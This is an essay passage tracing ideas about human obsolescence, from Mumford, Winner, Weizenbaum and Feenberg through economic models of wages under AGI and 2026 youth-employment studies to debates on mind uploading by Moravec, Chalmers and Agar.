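Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, was more interested in organisations that leave little room for discussion. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) he argued that the first complex machine was made of people. He borrowed an engineer's definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that uses energy to do work under human control. The workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids met this definition. Quarrymen, hauliers and masons each did one task, scribes carried orders and kept records, and a king whose subjects regarded him as a god directed them all. Mumford called this the megamachine, and thought modern states had rebuilt it with bureaucracies, computers and nuclear weapons.

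The megamachine absorbs people into a social organisation, as Ford's assembly line did, but on the scale of a whole society. The organisation uses each person for one function and can replace them with anyone else who performs it.

Archaeologists have since found evidence for the record-keeping, including the logbook of an official called Merer, whose crew shipped limestone for the Great Pyramid. They have also found that work gangs gave themselves names such as "Friends of Khufu", which suggests that the workers took some pride in the job. In about 1157 BC, the craftsmen who built the royal tombs near Thebes held the earliest strike on record because their grain rations were late. A ruler whose machine consists of people has to feed them and sometimes listen to them. Rulers have less reason to do so as engines and computers replace the human parts, so people could lose power even as their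 society becomes less like Mumford's megamachine.

### Winner on drift and reverse adaptation

Mumford hoped that something like a religious conversion would rescue people from the megamachine. Winner replied that people also misunderstood how technology worked, picturing it as a tool they could pick up for a purpose and put down afterwards.

One way the picture fails is that many sensible choices can add up to a result nobody chose. Winner called this technological drift, and illustrated it with Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips in the 1960s. Herders saw that it would let them round up their animals in a single operation, so they freely adopted it and gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer tame. The reindeer went wild, and fewer calves were born, perhaps because the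 chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost so much to buy and maintain that many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. A fairly equal society quickly divided into winners and losers.

Drift is a problem for democracies because interest groups usually form around harms that people can already see. By the time people know they have lost out, they can ask for compensation but can seldom prevent the change. Winner doubted that better forecasting would solve this, because he believed people partly want the surprises. In his view, they expect a new technology to do more good than its inventors planned, call the result progress and accept the damage that comes with it.

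The view of technology as a tool also fails when people change their goals to suit the equipment they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. He described five ways that managers of large technical organisations do this. They control their markets, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, look for a new mission when the old one ends, stimulate demand for what they supply, and announce a threat or shortage that only their expansion can meet. American power companies combined the last two in the 1970s when they advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

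Winner's example of an organization seeking a new mission is NASA. After landing people on the Moon, the job it had expanded to do, NASA proposed a space shuttle, trips to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up such a capable team. The shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011.

Winner admitted that reverse adaptation is not universal and predicted only that it would become more common as large systems spread. His prediction would be supported if organisations regularly outlived their purposes because their own staff supplied new ones. The record is mixed. Winner also mentions the American supersonic airliner, which Boeing was developing with federal money. Congress stopped the funding in 1971, although thousands of jobs depended on it.

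In each of his cases, people with careers and budgets to protect did the persuading, though he writes as if the systems themselves had wants. The problem is therefore more ordinary than his title suggests, and easier to tackle, because a legislature can refuse to pay those people.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Winner thanks his colleague Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for comments. In 1966 Weizenbaum had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that some users confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients.

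In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, so a computer can do it once somebody has supplied the rules and the values. Choosing needs judgement, which he thought people acquire by living a human life among other people. In the motorway case, a program can decide which route has the highest net benefit, but only after the council has chosen how much a wood is worth. Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as a judge's, even if computers could do them.

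He also thought computers helped people avoid responsibility. He wrote that when the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, officers set up the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports from the field into false ones for officials to read. The computers made no choice, but their printouts made the false reports look factual.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed the book harshly and called its moralising vehement and vague. He was right about the vagueness, since Weizenbaum gave no clear test for telling calculation from judgement. A present-day language model can produce a thoughtful argument about the value of a wood, so it is hard to maintain that machines can only apply rules they have been given. The distinction between calculation and judgement holds up better as a claim about responsibility, because voters can remove a councillor who undervalued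 the wood, and the councillor has to live near the road.

### Feenberg's case that users can change technology

Schelsky assumed that technical knowledge determines a single design. Feenberg argues in *Democratic Rationalization* that it almost never does. Designs are underdetermined, meaning that several would work, and people's interests and values settle which one gets built. People also redefine the problem as they go. Feenberg calls the opposite view determinism. In 2026, Petr Jedlička made the same charge against recent scenarios in which humans lose influence to AI.

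The bicycle is his simplest example. Late nineteenth-century buyers could choose a high-wheeler, which was fast and dangerous, or a "safety", which had two wheels of similar size. The two shared the market for years because young sportsmen wanted speed and other riders just wanted to get somewhere, although the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy early stage of the bicycle. Technical facts still mattered in the end. After Dunlop's air-filled tyre appeared in 1888, the safety became faster than the high-wheeler, and even the sportsmen switched.

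Feenberg also discusses the fight over Britain's Factory Bill of 1844. Mill owners treated child labor as a necessity because their machines were built for children, and Sir James Graham, the home secretary, warned that shorter hours could be fatal to trade. Parliament regulated anyway, and industry kept growing. Children eventually became pupils instead of workers, and employers came to rely on the skills they learned at school. The change was slow, since the 1844 Act limited younger children to about half a day's work but lowered the minimum age from nine to eight.

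American steamboat boilers show how a value becomes part of a design. They often exploded, and in 1816 Philadelphia consulted experts on how to make them safer. The Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations in 1837, but owners complained of the cost, and Congress passed an effective law only in 1852. By then about 5,000 people had died. Accidents fell quickly once boilers had thicker walls and safety valves. Physics determines how much pressure an iron wall can take, but not how many deaths are acceptable. Feenberg calls the standards that reflect such judgments a technical code. He observes that once a code is in force, nobody thinks of a safe boiler as an inefficient version of a dangerous one.

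He infers that the supposed conflict between efficiency and other values usually disappears once a better design arrives. That is too optimistic as a general rule. People can stop noticing a tradeoff that still exists; thicker walls, for example, still use more iron. Reform or redesign also worked in all three of his historical cases, so they show that technical systems can adapt to new demands, but not how often they do. The best evidence against him would be an industry that seriously tried to meet a new standard and could not survive it.

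Users themselves changed the purpose of the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone company gave its subscribers in the 1980s for looking things up in databases. The company had made it resemble a telephone so as not to put people off, and some users concluded that they should be able to talk to one another on it. Many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, often about sex, which its engineers had not planned. But users did not gain control of the network. The company still owned the lines and set the charges, and it had good reason to tolerate the chat because it billed for the time.

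In each of these cases, people who wanted a different design had some influence over those who could provide it. Bicycle buyers and Minitel users had money to spend, and some steamboat passengers could vote. The children in the mills had neither money nor votes, and depended on Lord Ashley to speak for them in Parliament.

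## Whether human labour can become worthless, from 1983

Mill owners fought the Factory Bill of 1844 because they needed child workers, but *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983) considered a future in which employers need hardly anybody. Wassily Leontief, an economist who had won a Nobel prize for measuring how industries supply one another, expected human labour to become less and less important in production, as horses had on farms until tractors replaced them.

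American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The animals pulled as well as before, but tractors pulled better and needed no feed when idle. For most of the previous century, though, machines had made horses more useful. Railways carried far more goods than wagons had, and horses hauled those goods to and from the stations, so the country had about five times as many horses and mules in 1900 as in 1840. An observer in 1900 could have concluded that engines increased the demand for horses. Demand for human work has also risen alongside the use of machines for two centuries, but the example of horses shows that such a trend can end.

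The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Workers would be in the same position if their labour were worth less than it costs them to live, even if it still had some value.

Unlike horses, people can own property, and someone with shares in the companies that make the machines can live on dividends after their wages disappear. But the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, so few of them could do this for long. People can also vote to tax the owners of machines and share out the money. There is a separate dispute about whether they would keep that power once the state no longer depended on their work.

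Another common reply to Leontief is that firms need customers, so an economy that stopped paying workers would destroy its own market. The technocrats said much the same in 1932. But customers' money need not come from wages. Firms could sell yachts to the owners of other firms, or machines to one another. The need for customers therefore protects people who lose their wages only if they have other income, from property or from the state.

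### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Economists often answer fears like Leontief's with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and should spend it where its lead is greatest.

Suppose a computer can do in an hour either 60 hours of human bookkeeping or 1,000 hours of human chemistry. If the computer keeps the books while 60 people do chemistry for an hour, they produce 60 hours' worth of each. If they swap, they produce the same amount of bookkeeping but 1,000 hours' worth of chemistry. Bookkeeping would therefore be a waste of the computer's time, even though it is sixty times as fast as a human bookkeeper.

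What the bookkeepers can earn depends on the price of the computer's time. The computer needs one minute to do an hour of their work. If computing is scarce and a drug company would pay $1,200 an hour for it, that minute is worth $20, so an employer gains by hiring a bookkeeper at any wage below $20 an hour. If computers become so plentiful that an hour costs $6, the minute costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents for an hour of the same work. In general:

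highest wage = machine time that replaces an hour of human work × price of machine time

Comparative advantage still holds at a wage of 10 cents. It implies that the bookkeeper has something worth selling, but not that the pay will cover the rent. It protects wages only while machine time stays expensive. Unlike Portugal in Ricardo's example, computers can be multiplied, and companies have a strong incentive to build more when an hour of computing sells for $1,200. Better software also lowers the highest wage the bookkeeper can earn. If the program needed one second instead of one minute, that wage would be 33 cents even with computing at $1,200 an hour.

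### If machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, builds this ceiling into a model of the whole economy. Restrepo assumes that computers become able to do every kind of valuable work, each using a finite amount of computing, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit.

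Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy is a likely example. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary because growth can continue without more of it. He shows that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose machines grow all the food and only people deliver it. If computing doubles, machines can grow twice as much, but the extra food rots in warehouses until somebody uses some of the computing to deliver it. People may keep driving vans alongside the machines, at a wage equal to the cost of the computing they save. They may also keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but only because they do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

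Wages therefore stop rising while output grows with computing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo gives an upper limit for it:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

When the computing available equals the amount it would take to replicate all human work, workers get at most half of all income. When it is 99 times that amount, they get at most 1%.

Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computers together matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, which would leave Q far below H. But replacing a worker seldom requires imitating a whole brain. A phone can beat any human at chess, and a computer can add two numbers in a single operation. The ceiling on wages could therefore take effect in many jobs long before computers match humanity's total brainpower.

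Restrepo also concludes, more surprisingly, that total wages would be higher after AGI than before it. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses everybody efficiently. So they must earn at least as much in the AGI economy. This refers to what wages can buy, so the wage could be 10 cents an hour if machines had made goods so cheap that 10 cents bought more than a day's pay does now.

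The argument concerns the total, so translators could lose while plumbers gained. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. The people in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to bid against the machines' owners for both. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such things, and that people own the land as well as their labour. The point about ownership holds for people as a whole, but not for tenants, who rent the land they use.

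### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less hopeful about wages. They divide work into very small tasks, rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each, and assume that machines become able to do them in that order. This weakens the argument that technology always creates new jobs. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of old tasks, such as reading an answer and deciding whether it is good enough, so machines that can do all the old tasks can also do the new job.

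The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one limits production. Wages stay high while people are scarce in the tasks that only they can do. But workers who lose their tasks to machines crowd into the ones that remain. Once those tasks have all the people they need, an extra worker can only do what a machine already does, for the same return, and competition brings everyone's wage down to that level. With the model's initial stock of equipment, this would happen once machines could do about 82% of tasks, up from 61% at the start. New equipment postpones it by making human labour more valuable, so wages depend on whether investment outpaces automation.

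Korinek and Suh simulated four cases, each starting with workers receiving 66% of income.

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages nearly keep up |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
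| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the wage meanwhile settles at a little over a third of its starting level.

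This seems to contradict Restrepo only because the two models compare the future with different starting points. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model start with a large stock of equipment, which makes them more productive. After full automation, they earn exactly what they could have produced without any equipment. Restrepo's workers start with only their labour, so they don't have that advantage to lose. Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic, because real workers use buildings, vehicles and machines, most of which belong to someone else.

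Their results also depend on other assumptions. If machines also do research, technology improves faster and raises the return on everything, including labour. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages are lower. When Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a 10% share of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Neither model includes unemployment, because in both, everyone who wants a job gets one at the going wage.

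### Work that buyers want a person to do

The ceiling on wages assumes that buyers do not care who does the work, but sometimes they do. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that a society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

If people spent a fifth of their income on services they would accept only from a human, and nearly all of that money went to the people providing them, labour's share of income would settle near a fifth, however cheap computing became. If the economy grew tenfold, labour's income would be about twice the size of the whole original economy.

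Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if the alternative were good enough. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". This is persuasive about medicine, where people mainly want to get well. It is much less persuasive about a priest hearing a confession or a singer on a stage, because the person is part of what people come for.

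It is hard to say how many workers such demand could support. People in the United States now keep roughly seven million horses, mostly for riding, racing and company. That is more than twice as many as in 1960, but only about a quarter of the number that once worked on farms.

### Two forecasts from the 2010s

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, researchers at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They first judged by hand, with help from machine-learning specialists, whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation required, and applied it to 702 occupations.

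Frey and Osborne had estimated only what share of jobs could technically be automated, but newspapers often reported their 47% as a forecast of job losses. In 2016 three economists writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the share at 9% after looking at what individual workers did instead of at their job titles. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. Frey and Osborne's second decade runs until 2033, so their total could still be right, but their ranking of occupations already looks poor. They gave roofers a 90% chance of automation and developers of application software about 4%, but people still put on roofs and language models now write a great deal of software.

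The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the fear its best-known name in *Homo Deus*, where he predicted a "useless class" of people who would be unemployable, not merely unemployed. In 2017 he suggested that this class might exist by 2050, but there is no sign of it yet. Harari worried particularly about middle-aged workers who would be unable to retrain, but in 2026 people looking for their first jobs seem to be having the most trouble.

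### What employment data showed in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked the payrolls of American firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations ranked highest.

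Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among more experienced workers. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Base pay hardly changed, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model everybody stays employed and workers lose out through lower wages.

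A French study published in October 2026 by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 8% in the least exposed. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year, and a 42% fall for young software developers. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring on all types of contract fell by 22% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in physical ones. Employers were therefore not simply switching to temporary contracts. But fewer young people also left their jobs, so the fall in hiring overstates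 the fall in employment.

In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada used labour force surveys going back to 2006 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or pushed people out of work. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that, in jobs with little exposure to AI, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In the jobs that AI could most easily take over, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggled to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, yet researchers who tried three methods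 found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable.

Even where young people in exposed jobs have clearly fallen behind, AI may not be the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) finds a 12% fall in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young Americans' employment. The study uses government records, so the basic pattern does not depend on one payroll company's clients.

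Remote work is harder to rule out. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly done on a computer, so they are largely the jobs that AI can affect. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a paper by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI mostly disappears once they separate it from the effect of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work. They acknowledge that it shrinks when they control for education, that it is smaller in national surveys, and that exposed and unexposed jobs had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

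Comparing firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that do not would be more informative. The Banque de France tried this with about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 were heavy users. Relative to the other firms, the heavy users' hiring of young people had weakened, but their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The bank measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the gap in hiring appeared, so it cannot tell whether AI led firms to hire fewer young people.

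AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some American and French occupations, though it is unclear by how much. A slow job market has probably hurt them more. Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* reports an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that a shortage of openings added 2.9 percentage points to unemployment among Americans aged 18 to 24 between April 2023 and late 2025, while a shift towards AI-related roles and specialised skills added 1.1. None of these figures suggests that human labour in general is close to losing its value but, just as the number of horses in 1900 was a poor guide to the number in 1960, they are a poor guide to what happens if machines become able to do most of the remaining tasks.

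### Why 49.6% is not a fall from 60%

Restrepo's model predicts that labour's share of income will fall, and in the United States it has been falling. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The textbook figure of about 60% for labour's share measures something different, so the gap between the two does not mean that workers have just lost a tenth of the economy.

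Suppose a country's gross domestic income is 100. Employees get 50 in pay and benefits, and self-employed people get 8. Another 16 covers the wear and tear of buildings and machines, 6 goes in taxes on production, and the remaining 20 is profit, rent and interest. Employees' share is 50%. Most measures of the labour share also count part of self-employed people's income as pay, because they work for it. If that part is 5, labour's total rises to 55. Many economists also leave out wear and tear, since nobody can spend it, and 55 out of the remaining 84 is 65%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate for the self-employed but covers only businesses, which excludes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

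The same measure was about 58% in 1970 and about 52% in 2022, so most of the decline to 49.6% came before ChatGPT. Some of the recent fall may also reflect the AI boom without any worker having lost a job to a machine. Data centres are full of chips that wear out or become outdated within a few years, and replacing them takes up a growing part of gross income.

Workers as a group can also earn more while labour's share of output falls. If output grew by 10% and total pay by 5%, labour's share would drop from 52% to 49.6%.

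## Joining human minds to machines, from 1988

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, described how people who could not keep up with machines might try to become machines themselves. He expected computers to match human intelligence within about fifty years and then surpass it. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he called mind transfer his solution to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area.

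Moravec wanted to move the mind out of the brain, and he rejected two milder remedies. Genetic engineers might design cleverer people, but those people would still think with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. Surgeons might put a brain into a robot body, much as Bernal had imagined, but this would not make the brain more intelligent.

### The operation

In Moravec's procedure, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the surface of the brain. Instruments in the hand record the chemistry of the top few millimetres of tissue and the pulses passing among its neurons. From these measurements the surgeon writes a program that models the layer, then runs it on a computer beside the table. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

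The patient then gets a button. Pressing it makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand replace the layer's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the computer is running the whole mind. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

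The button lets the patient detect an inaccurate program, but it cannot reassure them that an accurate one is conscious. The patient uses the rest of the brain to judge whether anything has changed, and an accurate program sends it the same signals the tissue would have sent. The patient would therefore report no difference whether or not the program felt anything.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned this kind of proposal into a forecast. He thinks people will accept one electronic part after another because each works better than the neurons it replaces. According to The New Atlantis, he predicted in 1999 that people would voluntarily "merge with technology", leaving hardly any ordinary humans by 2100. He claims that merging would let people keep pace with computers, on the assumption that a mind running on computers would improve as fast as they do. He also points out that signals travel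 through the brain at about 100 metres a second and through electronics at about 300 million, and infers that an electronic copy of a brain would think thousands to millions of times faster. That does not follow from signal speed alone, because a computer may need many steps to imitate what a neuron does in one.

### Whether the patient would survive

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers examined mind uploading in a 2010 paper on superintelligent machines. In *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), an excerpt from that paper, he asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original person.

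Chalmers considers whether consciousness would survive if silicon parts replaced a person's neurons one at a time, each responding to its inputs exactly as the neuron did. If experience vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely praising a red sunset. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a person could function normally while being so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that consciousness would probably last throughout.

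People can be very wrong about their own experience. Patients with a rare condition called Anton syndrome have gone blind but insist that they can see. However, they also have brain damage and walk into furniture, whereas a partial upload would behave perfectly. Chalmers has shown that doubting the upload's consciousness has a strange consequence, which is some reason to think the doubt is mistaken but doesn't prove it.

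In his argument about identity, he imagines a man called Dave whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month. The version below numbers the steps and adds the last stage.

1. Replacing 1% of a person's brain with a circuit that works in the same way leaves the same person.
2. If Dave this month is the same person as Dave last month, and so on back to the start, then Dave at the end is the same person as Dave at the start.
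3. So after 100 months, with no biological brain left, Dave is still Dave.
4. How fast the surgeons work makes no difference in principle.
5. So Dave would survive even if they replaced his whole brain at once.

Chalmers is fairly confident of the third step and unsure of the fifth. He would accept gradual uploading, but would hesitate to have his brain scanned and destroyed all at once.

The first premise resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Perhaps Dave likewise survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain gets replaced over the years, so anyone who thinks gradual replacement kills Dave has to explain why it doesn't kill everyone else. The reply is a good one, but ordinary replacement uses the same kind of material, while Dave's neurons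 are replaced with silicon.

### When the original is still there

Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming the brain. Two conscious beings now remember Dave's childhood. Chalmers calls them BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, who runs on the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his marriage. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Uploading that destroys the brain would then kill Dave and make a copy of him.

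Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. On this view, BioDave is Dave as long as he is alive, and otherwise DigiDave is. Whether DigiDave is Dave therefore depends on what happened to somebody else in another room, which Chalmers thinks some people will find unacceptable.

Duplicates are also a problem for the gradual version. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes imagined a ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one while somebody else saves the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them. If Moravec's surgeon kept each slice of tissue alive and reassembled the slices afterwards, there would be a man with Dave's original brain and a machine that, by Chalmers's first three steps, is Dave, but they cannot both be Dave. Gradual uploading therefore appeals partly because the surgeon throws away the original tissue, which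 leaves the machine as the only candidate.

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, offered a way out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is that somebody in the future will have memories, plans and a character that continue one's own in the right way, whether or not that person is identical to oneself. Two people could both continue Dave in this way, even though they could not both be Dave. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply open to those who regard uploading as survival, though it does not settle which of the two would own Dave's house.

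BioDave would also find this hard to accept. If the technicians told him an hour after the scan that they were now going to kill him, knowing that DigiDave was doing well would probably not comfort him. Parfit considered a similar case, in which a man is about to die while his replica lives on, and concluded that this is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted that his view was hard to believe. It may still be right, since people's fear of death evolved long before anyone could be copied, but a patient would need to be very sure of it before relying on it.

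Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. Burning a library's copy of *Hamlet* destroys that copy but not the play. Moravec thought a person was like the play, but BioDave, facing the technicians, would be more likely to think of himself as the copy.

Philosophers disagree about this. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an identical one from new matter, and 31% thought or leaned towards thinking the person would die. In a 2020 survey, just over half thought or leaned towards thinking that uploading itself would kill the person, and just over a quarter that the person would survive.

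### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) argues that this uncertainty is enough to settle what to do. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who held that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. Searle imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book that told him which Chinese characters to write in reply to Chinese messages. People outside would think he knew Chinese, but he would not understand a word. If Searle is right, an upload would talk like the patient without having any experiences.

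| | The upload would be conscious | The upload would not be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the brain** | You live, with whatever improvements a brain can take | You live, with whatever improvements a brain can take |
| **Upload and destroy the brain** | You live, with far greater powers | You die, and a machine replaces you |

Agar modelled this on Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because they might gain heaven and have little to lose. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End* he suggested that any chance of Searle's being right was enough reason not to upload. The philosopher Neil Levy objected, in *Searle's Wager* (2011), that nobody can avoid every action that carries some risk of death, such as crossing a road. Pascal could ignore the odds because the reward in his argument was infinite, but the gains and losses from uploading are finite.

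Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) recounts that Agar conceded this point. He now argues that the risk is substantial, not just above zero, because you should take seriously the possibility that informed people who honestly disagree with you are right. He suggests that even someone who is 80% confident that machines can be conscious should refuse to upload.

Whether 20% is too much depends on the stakes. Let B be the value of keeping the brain and U the value of a successful upload, and count death as zero. Uploading is then the better bet on average if

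0.8 × U > B, or U > 1.25 × B.

A one-in-five chance of death rules out uploading only if a successful upload would be worth less than 1.25 times as much as staying biological. Agar therefore needs to show that the extra benefit is small. He expects medicine to give people very long and healthy lives before uploading becomes possible. He says most of us would not trade a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million buys most of what we want. Likewise, he argues, modest improvements to the brain would satisfy most of the desires people now have, and radical ones might even remove desires they value, such as the wish to look after their children.

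The weak point in Agar's argument is his assumption that B stays high whatever other people do. He accepts that a patient with terminal cancer might reasonably upload, having little to lose. He also thinks there is "little chance of a stable social compact" between uploads, whose powers would keep growing, and people who had refused. If he is right, each person who uploads makes refusing less attractive for the rest. Each person could then have a good reason to gamble on uploading, even if they would all have preferred to keep their brains.

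The wager also works best for a single decision. Someone who accepts an implant to restore sight, then another to help a failing memory, may never face a choice between life and possible death. Agar advises people to stop before they replace the parts responsible for conscious thought, but he admits it may be hard to say exactly when the machine has taken over.

### Whether merging delays obsolescence or completes it

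Even a patient who survived might not stay useful for long. Suppose a lawyer with a brain implant takes two hours to review a contract, one hour reading and judging it with the brain and one hour checking it with the implant. If engineers made the implant a thousand times faster, the job would take about an hour. Making it a million times faster would save less than four seconds more. A machine that did all the work at a thousand times the original speed would finish in about seven seconds. The lawyer's brain would account for almost all of the delay, and clients would accept that only if its judgement were better than the machine's.

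In chess, working with machines kept people competitive only while they could see things the machines missed. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine further. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner can seldom improve on their moves.

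Moravec followed this process to its end in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), which imagines a future economy inside computers where programs and uploaded people work to pay for memory and processing time. Uploaded people need simulated bodies and senses, because people start to hallucinate when deprived of sensation, and this costs money that the other programs can save. Moravec compares an uploaded person to somebody in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To cut costs, the uploads give up their simulated bodies. They then replace their own thinking routines with better ones bought from the AIs, until the mind that remains "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

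On this account, merging with machines completes human obsolescence through a series of purchases that each made sense to the buyer. Moravec seems not to have minded. He looked forward to people trading memories so freely that they would mostly remember other people's lives, and he thought life, death and identity would lose their present meanings. But someone who had the operation in order to go on existing would get little of what they wanted.

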